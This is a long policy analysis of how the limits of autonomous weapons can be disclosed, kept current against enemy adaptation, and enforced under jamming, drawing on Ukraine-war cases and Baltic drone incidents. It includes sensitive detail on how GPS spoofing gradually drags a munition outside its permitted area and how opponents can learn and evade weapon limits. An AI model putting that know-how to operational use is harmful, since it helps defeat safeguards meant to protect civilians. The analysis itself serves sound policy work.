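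The principle works for ciphers because keys are hard to guess and easy to replace. Users choose a key at random, and a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A computer that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. With a good cipher, a nearly correct guess helps no more than any other wrong guess. If the enemy steals the key, the users can replace it in seconds, and the cipher is as secure as before.

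A weapon's recognition errors lack the properties that protect a cryptographic key. They aren't chosen at random, and there may be few enough for an enemy to find by trial. An imperfect decoy can still be useful, because one that works half the time draws half the missiles. If the enemy discovers an error, engineers may have to retrain the software, test it again and load it into every weapon in storage. The mission settings, such as the area and the starting time, are more like a key because a commander can change them before each launch. But there are few sensible values, and an enemy may be able to guess them from the state of the battle.

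Publication also helps ciphers more than it would help weapons. Mathematicians all over the world try to break a published cipher, and its users benefit if one of them finds a flaw before a criminal does. Few outsiders have the sensors, targets and ranges to test a missile. The opponents who have them work for foreign armed forces, which would not report any flaws they found.

The principle requires a system to remain safe even if the enemy knows how it works, but designers can meet that requirement without publishing anything. In this form, the principle applies well to weapons. Adversarial testers should receive a weapon's full specification, and a commander should count on a limit only if it holds against opponents who have read that specification. Secrecy then provides an additional margin of safety. If a weapon mistakes fuel tankers for tanks, and the case for using it depends on the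 enemy not knowing this, the commander has good reason to rely on it only until the enemy finds out.

### How secrets wear out

An enemy can learn a weapon's limits by watching how it behaves. Suppose soldiers drive a certain type of lorry past a weapon 30 times, and it never strikes. They can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that it strikes at most about one such lorry in ten. After 300 safe journeys, the figure is about one in 100. Testers use the same calculation when they see no failures, but the enemy does not need a test range. It does need the weapon to behave the same way each time, and drivers willing to risk being struck.

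A weapon's limits therefore stay secret longest when armed forces seldom use it. An army that launches a cheap munition every day lets the enemy observe it each time, but a missile that a navy saves for the first hour of a war may still come as a surprise.

Opponents can learn a weapon's limits more quickly by capturing one. In 1958 an American Sidewinder missile reportedly lodged in a Chinese fighter without exploding, and Soviet engineers used it to build a close copy. Loitering munitions that run out of fuel or fail to detonate may land in enemy territory with their sensors and software intact. Designers can encrypt the software or have it erased, but they cannot stop the enemy from examining the camera. Mission settings are less vulnerable if the munition erases them on landing. In the networked forces that Aurel Sari describes at EJIL: Talk!, one captured component may reveal little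 about the others.

States expect each other to do this. The December 2025 draft by the CCW GGE on LAWS would have let them keep or acquire minimal numbers of lethal autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, for training and for developing countermeasures. The draft also called for training operators in the capabilities and limitations of their weapons. Operators need this training to use the weapons lawfully, but it means that hundreds or thousands of people know the limits, and any of them may be captured, bribed or careless with a manual.

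### Between publication and secrecy

*Confidential review* would give the full specification and test results to security-cleared people outside the programme, such as a parliamentary committee, an independent inspectorate or an ally. They could check whether the evidence supports the limits without telling the enemy where the weapon makes mistakes. But few people would be looking for flaws. Experts took 17 years to find one flaw in a published three-message protocol, so a small panel with a tight deadline is unlikely to find every flaw in a missile. Confidential review also would not help foreign governments or the merchant captain.

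*Partial disclosure* would make some limits public and keep others secret. States could publish the longest time a weapon can remain active and the types of target it may strike, while withholding the weaknesses of its sensors. The rules on mines offer a precedent. Under the CCW's amended protocol of 1996, at least 90 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. Everyone can know these figures without knowing where the mines are. The protocol also requires armies to record the location of minefields and to share the records after active hostilities end. States could likewise record the settings of autonomous weapons and share them after the fighting, since investigators need them long after they have lost their value to the enemy.

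An enemy can use a published target type to avoid the weapon, but doing so sometimes weakens the enemy too. An army that gives up tanks because autonomous weapons target them loses the use of its tanks, just as it would if the weapons had destroyed them. Publishing target types therefore reduces a weapon's military value least when the targets are military objectives by nature, such as tanks. It reduces that value more when the targets are objects such as lorries, which an army could quickly exchange for other vehicles.

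Commanders can make a weapon harder to avoid by varying its settings unpredictably within a published maximum. If a munition always searches for targets for exactly 30 minutes and the enemy knows this, tank crews can hide for half an hour and then drive on. Suppose instead that the published maximum is 60 minutes and the commander picks the actual duration at random between zero and 60. The munition still searches for 30 minutes on average, but crews have to hide for the full hour to be certain it has stopped. Crews who leave after 45 minutes run a one-in-four risk that it is still searching.

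The commander loses no predictability, because the commander knows the duration before launch. If the munition's software chose the duration at random after launch, the commander would have to judge the attack as if it lasted the full hour, at least under the ICRC's standard that every possible strike must be lawful. In either case, testers have to show that the weapon works for the whole hour, and civilians can rely on the published maximum.

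Random settings can make a weapon harder for an enemy to avoid, but they do not stop the enemy from deceiving it within its limits. Software that mistakes a decoy for a tank will do so at any point in the weapon's operation. Engineers should not randomise the setting that decides when a weapon aborts because of civilians if this would sometimes make it more likely to attack when civilians are present. The enemy would find the weapon harder to predict, but civilians would be at greater risk on some days purely by chance.

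Publishing a weapon's maximum operating limits and having the rest reviewed confidentially seems the most defensible approach. This tells civilians the limits they can act on without giving opponents a list of sensor errors. Governments could still hide embarrassing results by classifying them, so the reviewers must be independent of the officials who bought the weapon.

### What states disclose now

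States mostly publish their policies but not the limits of particular weapons. The United States and the United Kingdom have published the directives that govern how they test and approve weapons. These directives set out what a weapon has to achieve, but not how any given weapon performed. States that review new weapons under Additional Protocol I do not have to publish the results. Manufacturers sometimes disclose more, and their sales brochures for loitering munitions often advertise range and flight time.

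The United States also has a form of confidential review. A December 2024 law requires the Pentagon to report to Congress every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Legislators can learn from these reports which weapons exist, but a list of approvals gives them much less information than a test record would.

The United Nations talks have not gone much further. The December 2025 draft by the CCW GGE on LAWS encouraged states to voluntarily exchange "relevant practices" in legal reviews, "bearing in mind national security considerations or commercial restrictions on proprietary information". A government could therefore describe how its lawyers conduct a review without disclosing their findings. The draft also called for states to limit the types of targets, duration, area and number of engagements, but did not ask them to disclose the limits they chose.

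According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said before the expert group adopted its report in September 2026 that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. Limits on where or how long a weapon operates fall outside that list, so a state that shares Türkiye's reading could still publish them.

At the preparatory meeting a week later, Russia's delegate said that states should decide for themselves on the forms and methods of human control, according to the United Nations transcript. Austria's delegate warned against a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". If each state chooses its own limits and keeps them secret, other states cannot tell whether an unexpected strike resulted from a malfunction, an opponent's successful deception of the weapon or the commander's intent.

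## How fast tactics change and how long reviews take

The third premise of the sceptical argument is that test evidence goes out of date in war because opponents adapt faster than testers can renew it. This depends on whether the time between enemy changes that matter to a weapon is shorter than the time an army needs to test and approve the weapon again. The war in Ukraine has produced several estimates of the first interval, but figures for the second are scarcer and rougher.

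### Estimates from Ukraine

Estimates of how fast drones and countermeasures change in Ukraine range from a week to a year, mostly because they describe different things. The shortest comes from Oleksandr Yakovenko, founder of the Ukrainian drone maker TAF Industries, who said in 2026 that Ukrainian firms revise their designs weekly, while European companies need three to five years to certify even minor upgrades. He had a strong motive to stress the contrast, since he was answering the head of the German arms company Rheinmetall, who had compared Ukrainian drone development to playing with Lego.

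Schwennesen, Hardy and Remler (2026) report that exchange in *Speed and Risk*, after visiting Ukrainian workshops and front-line units. Their own figure is an average of six months for the whole loop, in which technicians at the front report failures and engineers use the reports to improve the designs.

*Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt* (Patt, 2024), testimony to a U.S. congressional subcommittee, gives two figures in between. A new weapon works at its best for about two weeks before countermeasures emerge, and a radio lasts about three months before someone has to reprogram or replace it. Patt credits his examples from Ukraine to Jack Watling, a land-warfare specialist at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London. The longest estimate is a forecast from Ukrainian officials, who told The Washington Post in 2024 that they expected weapons then working well to become much less effective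 within a year.

These figures could all be right, since a countermeasure might appear within weeks, spread along the front over months and force a redesign after half a year. But none of them measures how often an enemy change invalidates a particular test result, which is what the third premise is about. They also come largely from drones that a person flies by radio, and a fully autonomous weapon may not share the weakness of depending on a radio link.

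The contest over those radio links shows how accurate evidence can go out of date. Before 2024, Russian forces brought down many Ukrainian drones by jamming the pilots' commands. In spring 2024, Ukrainian engineers distributed new software that encrypted the commands and let the drones switch frequencies. According to Schwennesen and colleagues, Russian forces then turned to jamming the drones' video feed. A test showing that the command link resisted jamming would still have been accurate, but a pilot whose video was jammed could no longer see where the drone was going.

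### The Excalibur shell

The best-known decline is Excalibur's. Excalibur is an American 155-millimetre artillery shell that uses satellite navigation to steer to coordinates the gun crew enters before firing. The United States had quietly supplied it to Ukraine by September 2022, according to a Bloomberg story relayed by The Kyiv Independent (2022). It could reportedly land within two metres of its target.

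Watling and Sylvia (2025), in *Competitive Electronic Warfare in Modern Land Operations*, put the hit rate at 70 per cent when the shell first arrived. Most early misses happened because the people calling for fire gave the wrong coordinates. By August 2023, at the height of a Ukrainian offensive, only 6 per cent of the shells landed on target. Watling and Sylvia attribute the fall to Russian electronic warfare.

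Confidential Ukrainian assessments show a similar decline. According to The Washington Post, which obtained them, observers saw more than half of the shells hit their targets in early 2023 and fewer than a tenth several months later. The New York Times reported that the researchers had data on nearly 3,000 shells, fired between December 2022 and August 2023 on the Kherson, Kharkiv and Bakhmut fronts.

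The speed of the fall is less certain than its size. Patt, citing Watling, told Congress that it took six weeks. But Watling's later paper with Sylvia dates the 6 per cent figure to August 2023, about eleven months after the shell's presence in Ukraine became public, and the Ukrainian assessment describes a decline over months. *Electronic warfare. The latest in the battle of jamming with electronic beams* (Carmona, 2023) summarises an article in The Economist that treats March 2023 as the turning point. Six weeks may describe the steepest part of the decline, but it is a poor estimate of the time from first use to failure.

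The final hit rate is also approximate. The Ukrainian researchers warned that crews fired far fewer shells late in the period, and that many of those landed unobserved. Suppose observers watched 50 late shots and counted three hits, or 6 per cent. With 95 per cent confidence, the true rate could then be anywhere from about 1 to 17 per cent, though even 17 per cent would be a collapse. Jamming may not fully explain the drop, because guided shells from other Western countries also became less effective, including some that did not rely on satellite navigation, and the researchers did not know why.

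No fix arrived in time for Excalibur. Crews had largely stopped using it, partly because it took so long to program, and the United States stopped deliveries in late 2023. The manufacturer of the JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a satellite-guided one, did respond. The kit reached Ukraine in February 2023, and the Washington Post reports that hit rates dropped within weeks, with bombs missing by between 20 metres and 1.2 kilometres. An improved version arrived in May, but Russia then stepped up its countermeasures, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July. The fix had taken about three months, and Russia reduced its effect in about two, although the bombs still hit more than 60 per cent of the time for much of the year.

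Some weapons remained more accurate. Nearly 90 per cent of the small GBU-39 bombs that Ukrainian aircraft dropped hit their targets. But Ukraine received the first of these bombs in November 2023 and finished the assessments in April 2024, so Russia had had at most about five months to adapt.

None of these weapons selects its own targets, so their decline is only indirect evidence about the limits on autonomous weapons. A lower hit rate makes a weapon less useful, but whether it also makes the weapon less predictable depends on where the misses land. A bomb that lands 1.2 kilometres off course may hit a village that the commander thought was safe. Jamming did not increase the maximum range of an Excalibur shell, though, so its crew could still tell which villages were out of range.

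### How long approval takes

An updated weapon may need engineering tests, a legal review, approval from senior officials and a security check on its software. States seldom publish how long these steps take. The U.S. directive on autonomous weapons sets no deadline for legal reviews or reviews by senior officials, and the approvals have no expiry date.

The best available figures are for the security check. Officials must grant an *authority to operate* before the U.S. military runs new software on its systems. Patt testified that this can take months or even years, and that one part of the military often does not accept another's authorisation, so a developer may have to repeat the process. Planning, testing and delivering a new block of software for the F-35 fighter can take years. Patt was arguing for reform and chose examples of delay. However, an unnamed U.S. defence official told The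 Washington Post that the Pentagon and manufacturers had sometimes sent Ukraine solutions within hours or days, but gave no examples.

In 2026 the Pentagon moved to shorten several of these steps. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September. Three weeks later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on counter-drone weapons. Vincent (2026) writes in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that the memorandum requires officials to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as an operational risk. A single process is meant to cut the wait for an authority to operate from months to days or weeks, and a task force will keep a shared collection of hazard assessments for safety reviews.

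Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance on 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that officials must now record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The military still has to complete legal reviews and send them to the Pentagon's General Counsel.

The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin operating by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that part of the command's approved mission is to "operationalize adaptation". The command's planners have until 31 December 2026 to consult Congress about giving it powers to buy equipment. If Congress passes no law, the planners expect the defence secretary to delegate existing powers.

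These changes mainly speed up the decisions around testing. The faster authority to operate, for example, is only for systems that testers have already validated, so it doesn't shorten the tests. The "risk of inaction" rule could still affect the quality of the tests. An official who asks for another month of trials now has to record the danger of waiting, and Vincent mentions no matching duty for an official who approves a weapon too early.

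### When the enemy changes and the weapon does not

The rules on re-approval cover changes to a weapon much more fully than changes in the enemy. The U.S. Department of Defense requires a new senior review for a modified version of an approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially. Because this requirement covers modified weapons, it does not expressly call for a new senior review if Russia builds a new jammer and the Americans leave their weapon unchanged.

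The directive also requires officials to verify, before fielding a weapon, that someone will monitor its operating environment, data and use for changes that could contribute to failures. The service that owns the weapon must then identify when such changes call for more tests. Commanders must also use weapons in a manner consistent with their testing and approval, so an approval that names the expected countermeasures would restrict use against other countermeasures. The directive does not specify how quickly the monitors must notice a change, or whether commanders must stop using the weapon while testers run those tests.

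The December 2025 draft by the CCW GGE on LAWS has a wider gap. It says states should review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its anticipated effects, but it does not call for a review when only the enemy has changed. The draft partly fills this gap by banning the use of weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited, because that ban applies to the circumstances of each use.

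| What has changed | U.S. directive | December 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon | New tests, and new senior approval if the differences are substantial | Legal review if the effect is significant |
| Only the enemy | Monitoring, and new tests if needed | No new review, but no use if the effects cannot be anticipated |

The gap has a practical explanation. A modification has a date, a budget and an office that ordered it, so a rule can easily attach a review to it. An enemy's new decoy has none of these, and the army may not hear of it for weeks. But the gap gives a service a reason not to repair an outdated weapon, since a repair may require a new review, while a service that leaves the weapon alone need only show that it is monitoring the situation. The draft would leave much of the burden with the commander, who must judge at the moment of use whether old evidence still applies and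 may know less about the weapon than anyone who tested it.

### A six-week cycle

A simple model shows how much the length of a review matters. Suppose the enemy changes its methods every *T* weeks, each change voids all earlier evidence, and a new review starts at once and takes *R* weeks. If the review is shorter than the cycle, the share of time in which the evidence is out of date is:

share out of date = *R* / *T*

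If the enemy changes its methods every six weeks, a two-week review after each change leaves the evidence out of date a third of the time. With a 26-week review, the evidence is always out of date, because the enemy changes its methods four more times before the review ends, in weeks 6, 12, 18 and 24. More reviewers would not help, because even if a new team started after every change and one finished every six weeks, each would be reporting on conditions that were four changes old.

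Assuming that reviews start at once understates how often the evidence is out of date. If an army needs a week to notice each change, the two-week review leaves its evidence out of date half the time. The assumption that changes come at regular intervals matters less. If changes came at random, every six weeks on average, and reviews did start at once, the evidence would be current whenever no change had occurred in the past *R* weeks. The probability of this is e^(−*R*/*T*), where *R* is the length of the review and *T* is the average time between changes. That gives 72 per cent for the two-week review and about 1 per cent for the 26-week one.

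The assumption that every change voids all the evidence is the least realistic. When Russian forces switched from jamming commands to jamming video, the switch would not have affected a munition that neither receives commands nor sends video. Suppose only some of the enemy's changes affect what the testers certified:

| Share of changes that matter | Time between them | Out of date with a 2-week review | Out of date with a 26-week review |
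|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6 weeks | 33% | 100% |
| One in five | 30 weeks | 7% | 87% |
| One in ten | 60 weeks | 3% | 43% |
| One in fifty | 300 weeks | 1% | 9% |

The slow review is useless in the first row and tolerable in the last, so whether the third premise holds depends on which row describes the weapon. That depends on what the testers certified. New netting or paint may invalidate a finding that a munition recognises tanks 95 per cent of the time. But if the testers certified that it stops attacking 20 minutes after launch, and its timer needs no outside signal, almost nothing the enemy does on the battlefield will affect that result.

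Enemies look for ways to make a successful weapon fail, so evidence that a weapon is effective probably belongs in one of the upper rows. Evidence that it spares civilians may last longer, because an enemy army usually gains more from making the weapon miss than from making it hit civilians. But efforts to make it miss can also endanger civilians. A weapon drawn to a decoy beside an apartment block can miss a real tank and kill the people who live there.

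### Keeping evidence current

One remedy is to give test evidence an expiry date, after which nobody may rely on it until testers have renewed it. If changes that matter come at random, on average every 30 weeks, the evidence must expire after about three weeks to have at least a 90 per cent chance of still being current. If they come on average every 300 weeks, it can last for about 32. An army could therefore let evidence about timers last longer than evidence about recognising vehicles.

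An army under attack will not put away a useful weapon because its certificate has passed a fixed expiry date, and officials would probably issue waivers. In some cases, it would be better for evidence to lapse after an event, such as the enemy capturing an intact weapon or the hit rate falling below a set level. A fixed date could serve as a fallback for weapons that an army seldom fires.

Approving a range of variants in advance avoids some of the delay. Reviewers might agree that engineers can change a radio's frequencies, or adjust a recognition threshold between two tested values, without another review. The U.S. directive leaves room for this, since a weapon that falls within a previous senior approval does not need a new one. This works for changes that engineers can foresee. It would have covered a new frequency for a drone's command link, but probably not the move to fibre-optic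 cable, which Ukrainian and Russian forces adopted because jammers cannot affect it. Those who draft the approval may also be tempted to word the range so broadly that it excludes nothing.

Under continuous testing, engineers would run the current software against each new countermeasure as soon as reports of it arrive. This depends on good reports, which are easier to get about some failures than others. Excalibur's decline, for example, was easy to detect. If a shell hits 70 per cent of the time, the chance of four misses in a row is less than 1 per cent, so a crew that saw this happen would soon suspect that something had changed.

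A rise in wrongful strikes is much harder to notice. Suppose a countermeasure raises the share of strikes that hit civilian objects from 0.2 to 2 per cent. An army would need to observe about 150 strikes to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one such mistake. One mistake would prove little, because the chance of at least one in 150 strikes was already 26 per cent at the old rate. An army can therefore learn from combat data within days that a weapon has stopped working, but it may take months, and several deaths, to learn that it has become more dangerous to civilians. To find that kind of failure sooner, testers have to recreate the countermeasure themselves.

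Armies can also let units update weapons in the field. Patt reports that Ukrainian units able to reprogram their own drones reach about 50 per cent "efficiency", while those that depend on companies struggle to reach 20 per cent. Patt does not define the term, and the units with programmers may be better in other ways, but a gap of that size would explain why armies want units to be able to reprogram their own weapons. RUSI's *Airborne Electromagnetic Warfare is Critical for NATO’s Airpower Edge* similarly calls for Europe to greatly expand its capacity to update electronic-warfare data for aircraft quickly.

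Adapting weapons quickly to new tactics makes it less certain that soldiers launch the weapon reviewers approved. Schwennesen and colleagues observe that technicians sometimes alter a system immediately before use, giving it characteristics that no one has reviewed. Volunteers, companies and soldiers may all have contributed to the design, so it may be unclear which of them is responsible for a wrongful strike.

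### Whether an update restores the old evidence

A rapid update can make a weapon work again, but its old test results may not apply to the updated version. If engineers fit a shell with a receiver that resists jamming better, the earlier evidence about its fuse and warhead mostly still holds, but they need new evidence about its navigation. If they retrain recognition software on pictures of a new decoy, the old results apply only to the previous version. Retraining can change how the software responds to objects that have nothing to do with the decoy, so the new version may reject the decoy but start mistaking fuel tankers for tanks.

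Engineers therefore have to repeat the old tests after an update to see whether anything has become worse, and add new ones to see whether the fix works. The U.S. Department of Defense requires the repeat tests, to confirm that changes have not degraded critical safety features. If an update gives the weapon a new mode of operation, engineers may have to test that separately. Before fielding the weapon, they must also show that they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. That shows how quickly they can change the software, but checking the change is usually harder and can take much longer.

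If the evidence for a weapon is 1,500 random trials without a failure, its engineers need another 1,500 after retraining. At ten live trials a day, that takes about 21 weeks, and an enemy that changes tactics every six weeks will have changed them three times. A computer running one simulated trial a second finishes in 25 minutes. The directive calls for automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible, and for recognition software they are probably the only way to keep up with the enemy's changes. But a simulation can include a new decoy only after someone has observed it well enough to model it, and a mistake in the model will affect all 1,500 trials.

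Designers can reduce the problem by separating the parts of a weapon that enforce its limits from the parts they expect to update. If the timer that ends the attack runs on its own circuit, engineers can retrain the recognition software every week without invalidating the evidence about the timer. The third premise is then false for the time limit, even where tactics change every fortnight. It remains a serious objection to relying on the recognition software there, unless testers can recreate countermeasures and check the updates faster than the enemy invents new ones.

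## Whether a jammed weapon can tell if it is within its limits

A timer inside a weapon keeps running even if the enemy jams every radio signal. A limit on where the weapon may strike is harder to enforce, because the weapon usually calculates its position from satellite signals, which an opponent can block or fake. So whether the weapon or its user can tell when it has left the tested conditions depends on the limit and how the weapon measures it, whereas the sceptic's fourth premise denies that they can tell.

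### How a weapon enforces a geographic limit

A commander who wants strikes only inside a certain square enters the coordinates of its corners before launch. In flight, the weapon repeats these steps several times a second:

1. Its receiver picks up signals from at least four navigation satellites. Each signal gives the satellite's position and the time of transmission.
2. The receiver multiplies each signal's travel time by the speed of light to find its distance from that satellite. From four distances it calculates its latitude, longitude and altitude, and the error of its own clock.
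3. The software adds the target's range and bearing to this position, to find where a strike would land.
4. The software checks whether that point is inside the square by more than a safety margin. If it is, the weapon may strike. If not, the weapon holds fire, turns back or ends its mission.

The final check is simple arithmetic, which engineers can test very thoroughly. Finding the target's position adds a modest error. At two kilometres, for instance, a one-degree bearing error moves the calculated point by 35 metres. The satellite signals are much easier to attack because they travel about 20,000 kilometres and reach the ground at roughly 10⁻¹⁶ watts. A ten-watt jammer 25 kilometres away, with a clear line of sight, produces a signal tens of thousands of times stronger at the receiver.

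In ComplexDiscovery's *Estonia scrambled jets over a drone no official has identified*, Ivo Müürsepp, a lecturer at Tallinn University of Technology, describes jamming as "shouting over the real signal". A jammed receiver loses the satellite signals and normally reports that it has no position. The weapon's software can then detect that it lacks the position data it needs to enforce a geographic limit.

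Good spoofing gives no such warning. The spoofer transmits imitation satellite signals that are slightly stronger than the real ones and at first match their timing. Once the receiver follows the imitations, the spoofer gradually changes their timing, and each microsecond of change alters the calculated distance to a satellite by 300 metres. The receiver continues to report a strong signal and a precise but false position.

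Suppose a munition is circling at the centre of a five-kilometre square, and a spoofer makes its calculated position drift west at two metres per second. The autopilot compensates by steering east. After 25 minutes the munition is three kilometres east of the centre and 500 metres outside the square, but it still passes its own geographic check.

An opponent can also combine the two methods by jamming a receiver until it loses the satellites and then sending it false signals when it searches for them again. Designers therefore cannot assume that a weapon's position estimate is reliable as soon as the signal returns.

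### Internal and external measurements

A weapon can check an *internally measured limit*, such as one on elapsed time or number of strikes, without outside signals. It can check an *externally sensed limit*, such as one based on its position or the presence of civilians, only by sensing the world.

| Limit | What the weapon measures | How an opponent could falsify the measurement |
|---|---|---|
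| Elapsed time | Its own clock | Tamper with the weapon or its software |
| Number of strikes | Its own count of warheads released | Tamper with the weapon or its software |
| Fuel | The level in its tank | Tamper with the weapon or its software |
| Position | Usually satellite signals | Transmit false signals |
| Visibility | Camera images | Make smoke |
| Presence of civilians | Shapes, heat and movement | Hide or imitate the signs |

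An opponent with a transmitter can falsify the position readings of every weapon in range that depends on the same signals. The opponent can falsify an internal measurement, such as elapsed time, only by reaching the weapon itself, perhaps through a supplier or a cyberattack, and may have to do so again for each batch. An ordinary quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million is off by only 0.07 seconds after an hour.

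Designers can lose this advantage by accident, because many devices set their clocks by satellite, and a spoofer who falsifies the position may be able to falsify the time too. A weapon's timer should therefore count from launch on its own clock. A fuel limit restricts flying time more reliably than distance, since a tailwind of 40 kilometres an hour carries an aircraft an extra 40 kilometres in an hour.

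Some external measurements are harder to falsify than others. Designers replace satellite navigation with measurements of fixed terrain features such as hills, which an enemy can obscure with smoke but cannot move.

### Inertial navigation

Inertial navigation needs no outside signal once the weapon has a starting position, so radio jamming can't disrupt it. Accelerometers measure changes in the weapon's speed and direction, while gyroscopes measure how it rotates. Software adds up the accelerations to find the velocity, and the velocities to find the position. But each small measurement error stays in the total, so the calculated position drifts away from the true one.

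A good aircraft system may drift by about one nautical mile, or 1,852 metres, in an hour. If the drift is linear, then after *t* minutes without a reliable outside position it amounts to:

drift in metres = 1,852 × *t* / 60

To be sure of striking only inside the square, the weapon has to keep its strikes at least that far from every edge by its own calculation. The usable part of a five-kilometre square shrinks as follows:

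| Time since last reliable position | Drift | Share of the square still usable |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 154 m | 88% |
| 10 minutes | 309 m | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 926 m | 40% |
| 60 minutes | 1,852 m | 7% |
| 81 minutes | 2,500 m | None |

Linear drift is a simplification, because real inertial errors partly rise and fall over a cycle of about 84 minutes. A manufacturer's drift rate is also often a statistical figure. If half of all flights drift faster than the stated rate, a margin that covers 95 per cent of all flights must be about twice as large as one based on that rate. The usable area then disappears after about 39 minutes.

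Systems this good can cost tens of thousands of dollars, which is expensive for a munition that flies once. Cheaper sensors produce larger errors. If an accelerometer is wrong by a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, the position error grows with the square of the time, reaching about 440 metres after five minutes and 1.8 kilometres after ten. A poor gyroscope is worse, because the software's estimate of which way is down gradually drifts and part of gravity is counted as forward acceleration. The resulting position error grows with the cube of the time. A gyroscope that drifts by ten degrees an hour produces an error of about 2.1 kilometres in five minutes, and eight times as much in ten.

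Manufacturers have good reason to improve these sensors. Katola (2026), in *Ukraine finds US-made navigation sensor inside Russia's new jet-powered drone*, reports that Ukrainian intelligence found a sensor that reduces gyroscope drift. Flying faster also reduces drift over a given distance, because drift depends on time, not distance. On a 100-kilometre flight, the system in the table drifts about 930 metres at 200 kilometres an hour, but only about 460 metres at 400.

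Inertial navigation can also expose spoofing. The spoofer in the earlier example moves the calculated position by 120 metres in the first minute, while the inertial system should drift by only 31 metres, so software that compares the two can raise an alarm. A spoofer who moves the position by less than half a metre per second would escape this check, but the false position would still have to stay close to the inertial one. In the worst case, after ten minutes the inertial position could be off by 309 metres and the false position by another 309 metres in the same direction, for a total error of about 620 metres.

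Comparing the satellite position with an inertial one can reveal spoofing only if satellite signals do not influence the inertial calculation. Many navigation systems continually use satellite positions to correct inertial drift. In such a system, a spoofer who shifts the satellite position gradually can shift the inertial position with it, so the two still agree.

### Maps, antennas and radio links

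A weapon can correct its inertial drift by comparing the ground with a stored map. Some missiles measure the height of the terrain beneath them and match the sequence of hills and valleys to the map. Others match camera images to earlier aerial photographs. If a weapon finds a correct match every ten minutes, its drift stays below about 310 metres, plus the error of the match itself. These methods can fail at sea, where there are no hills, over fields that look alike, or when snow, smoke or bombardment makes the photographs useless.

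Gov.pl's *When GPS lies* notes that interference typically affects all satellite navigation systems at once, so a receiver that loses America's GPS probably can't switch to Europe's Galileo. There has been more progress against spoofing. Galileo's operator launched a service on 24 July 2025 that lets receivers check whether navigation data are authentic, according to Grey Dynamics' *Russian Jamming and Spoofing Threatens the Baltics*. The service makes false data easier to reject, but it does not stop jamming, and an opponent may still be able to record genuine signals and retransmit them after a delay.

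Directional antennas make jamming harder. They combine several receiving elements to reduce the weapon's sensitivity in the direction of the jammer while still receiving signals from satellites elsewhere in the sky. An antenna with four elements can generally suppress three jammers. Müürsepp describes a Russian network of many small jammers, each covering a radius of about 25 kilometres and reportedly mounted on structures such as mobile-phone towers. A drone flying through such a network may meet more jammers at once than its antenna can suppress.

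A radio link lets an operator compare the weapon's camera picture with a map, and ground stations or other aircraft can help locate it. Jammers can attack these links too.

A weapon that uses several methods is much harder to deceive, because an opponent would have to falsify them all consistently. But when the methods disagree, the software has to determine which one is wrong and how to respond. Leahy and colleagues think an autonomous system should itself assess how much a change has weakened its original verification and, for example, alert its users that it has become less reliable. Such an alert is little use if the enemy has jammed the operator's link. Software that detects unfamiliar inputs may help with the assessment, but it also makes errors.

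### Drones that strayed into Finland and the Baltic states

Drones have strayed far off course during Ukraine's attacks on Russian ports and refineries near the Baltic Sea. The official accounts do not describe these drones as autonomous weapons, so the incidents are evidence about navigation under electronic attack and only indirectly about weapons that select their own targets.

Demokraatti's *Suomeen harhautuneissa drooneissa räjähteitä* (2026) reports that the Finnish police and border guard investigated four drones that came down in Finland in the spring of 2026. They found that the drones were Ukrainian and that nobody had aimed them at Finland. Strong satellite-navigation interference over the eastern Gulf of Finland, together with the weather, had contributed to their leaving their routes. All four carried explosives. One blew up when it hit trees, and the authorities destroyed the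 other three in controlled explosions. Ukraine had already apologised to Finland in March and blamed Russian electronic warfare, according to Meduza (2026).

Estonian investigators could not establish the exact route of a drone that fell in a field in Tartu County in August 2025, or whose actions had brought it there. They examined the wreckage and residents' recordings of its sound. ComplexDiscovery reports that they concluded the drone was Ukrainian and found no sign that Estonia was the target. Getting further evidence would have required help from Russia, which was not cooperating, and prosecutors closed the case that December.

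In March 2026, drones crashed in all three Baltic states within about two days. Hyndle-Hussein, Chmielewski and Tarociński (2026), in *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones*, judge that the one in Lithuania crashed because Russian electronic warfare diverted it during an attack on the oil terminal at Primorsk. They think the same thing probably caused the crashes in Latvia and in Estonia, where one drone hit the chimney of the Auvere power plant. ERR News' *EDF commander* reports that Estonia's military commander, Andrus Merilo, also thought electronic warfare was the likely cause and pointed to noticeable GPS interference.

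Later official statements are similarly cautious. The Latvian Ministry of Defence's *The drone shot down in Balvi Municipality* (2026) gives Russian electronic warfare as the "most likely" cause of a drone incursion from Belarus on 14 August. The Estonian Defence Forces said Russia was jamming and spoofing GPS when a Romanian fighter shot down a drone over Estonia in May.

By December, 39 Ukrainian drones had entered Estonian airspace on 12 days, and six had fallen on Estonian territory, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). The defence minister, Martin Herem, compared this with the thousands of drones that had attacked Russian targets near Estonia. If there were at least 2,000 of those, at most about 2 per cent are known to have entered Estonia. The share that went off course must be higher, because this figure leaves out drones that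 strayed over Russia or into other countries. Estonia may also have missed some, since its radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently.

Electronic warfare may not explain every case. Herem also mentioned mistakes in setting routes, technical faults and physical damage from Russian air defences. He had no confirmed explanation for a drone that reached Estonia on 11 November after crossing Lithuania and Latvia. Sytas and Golubkova (2026) report in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* that at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace that night.

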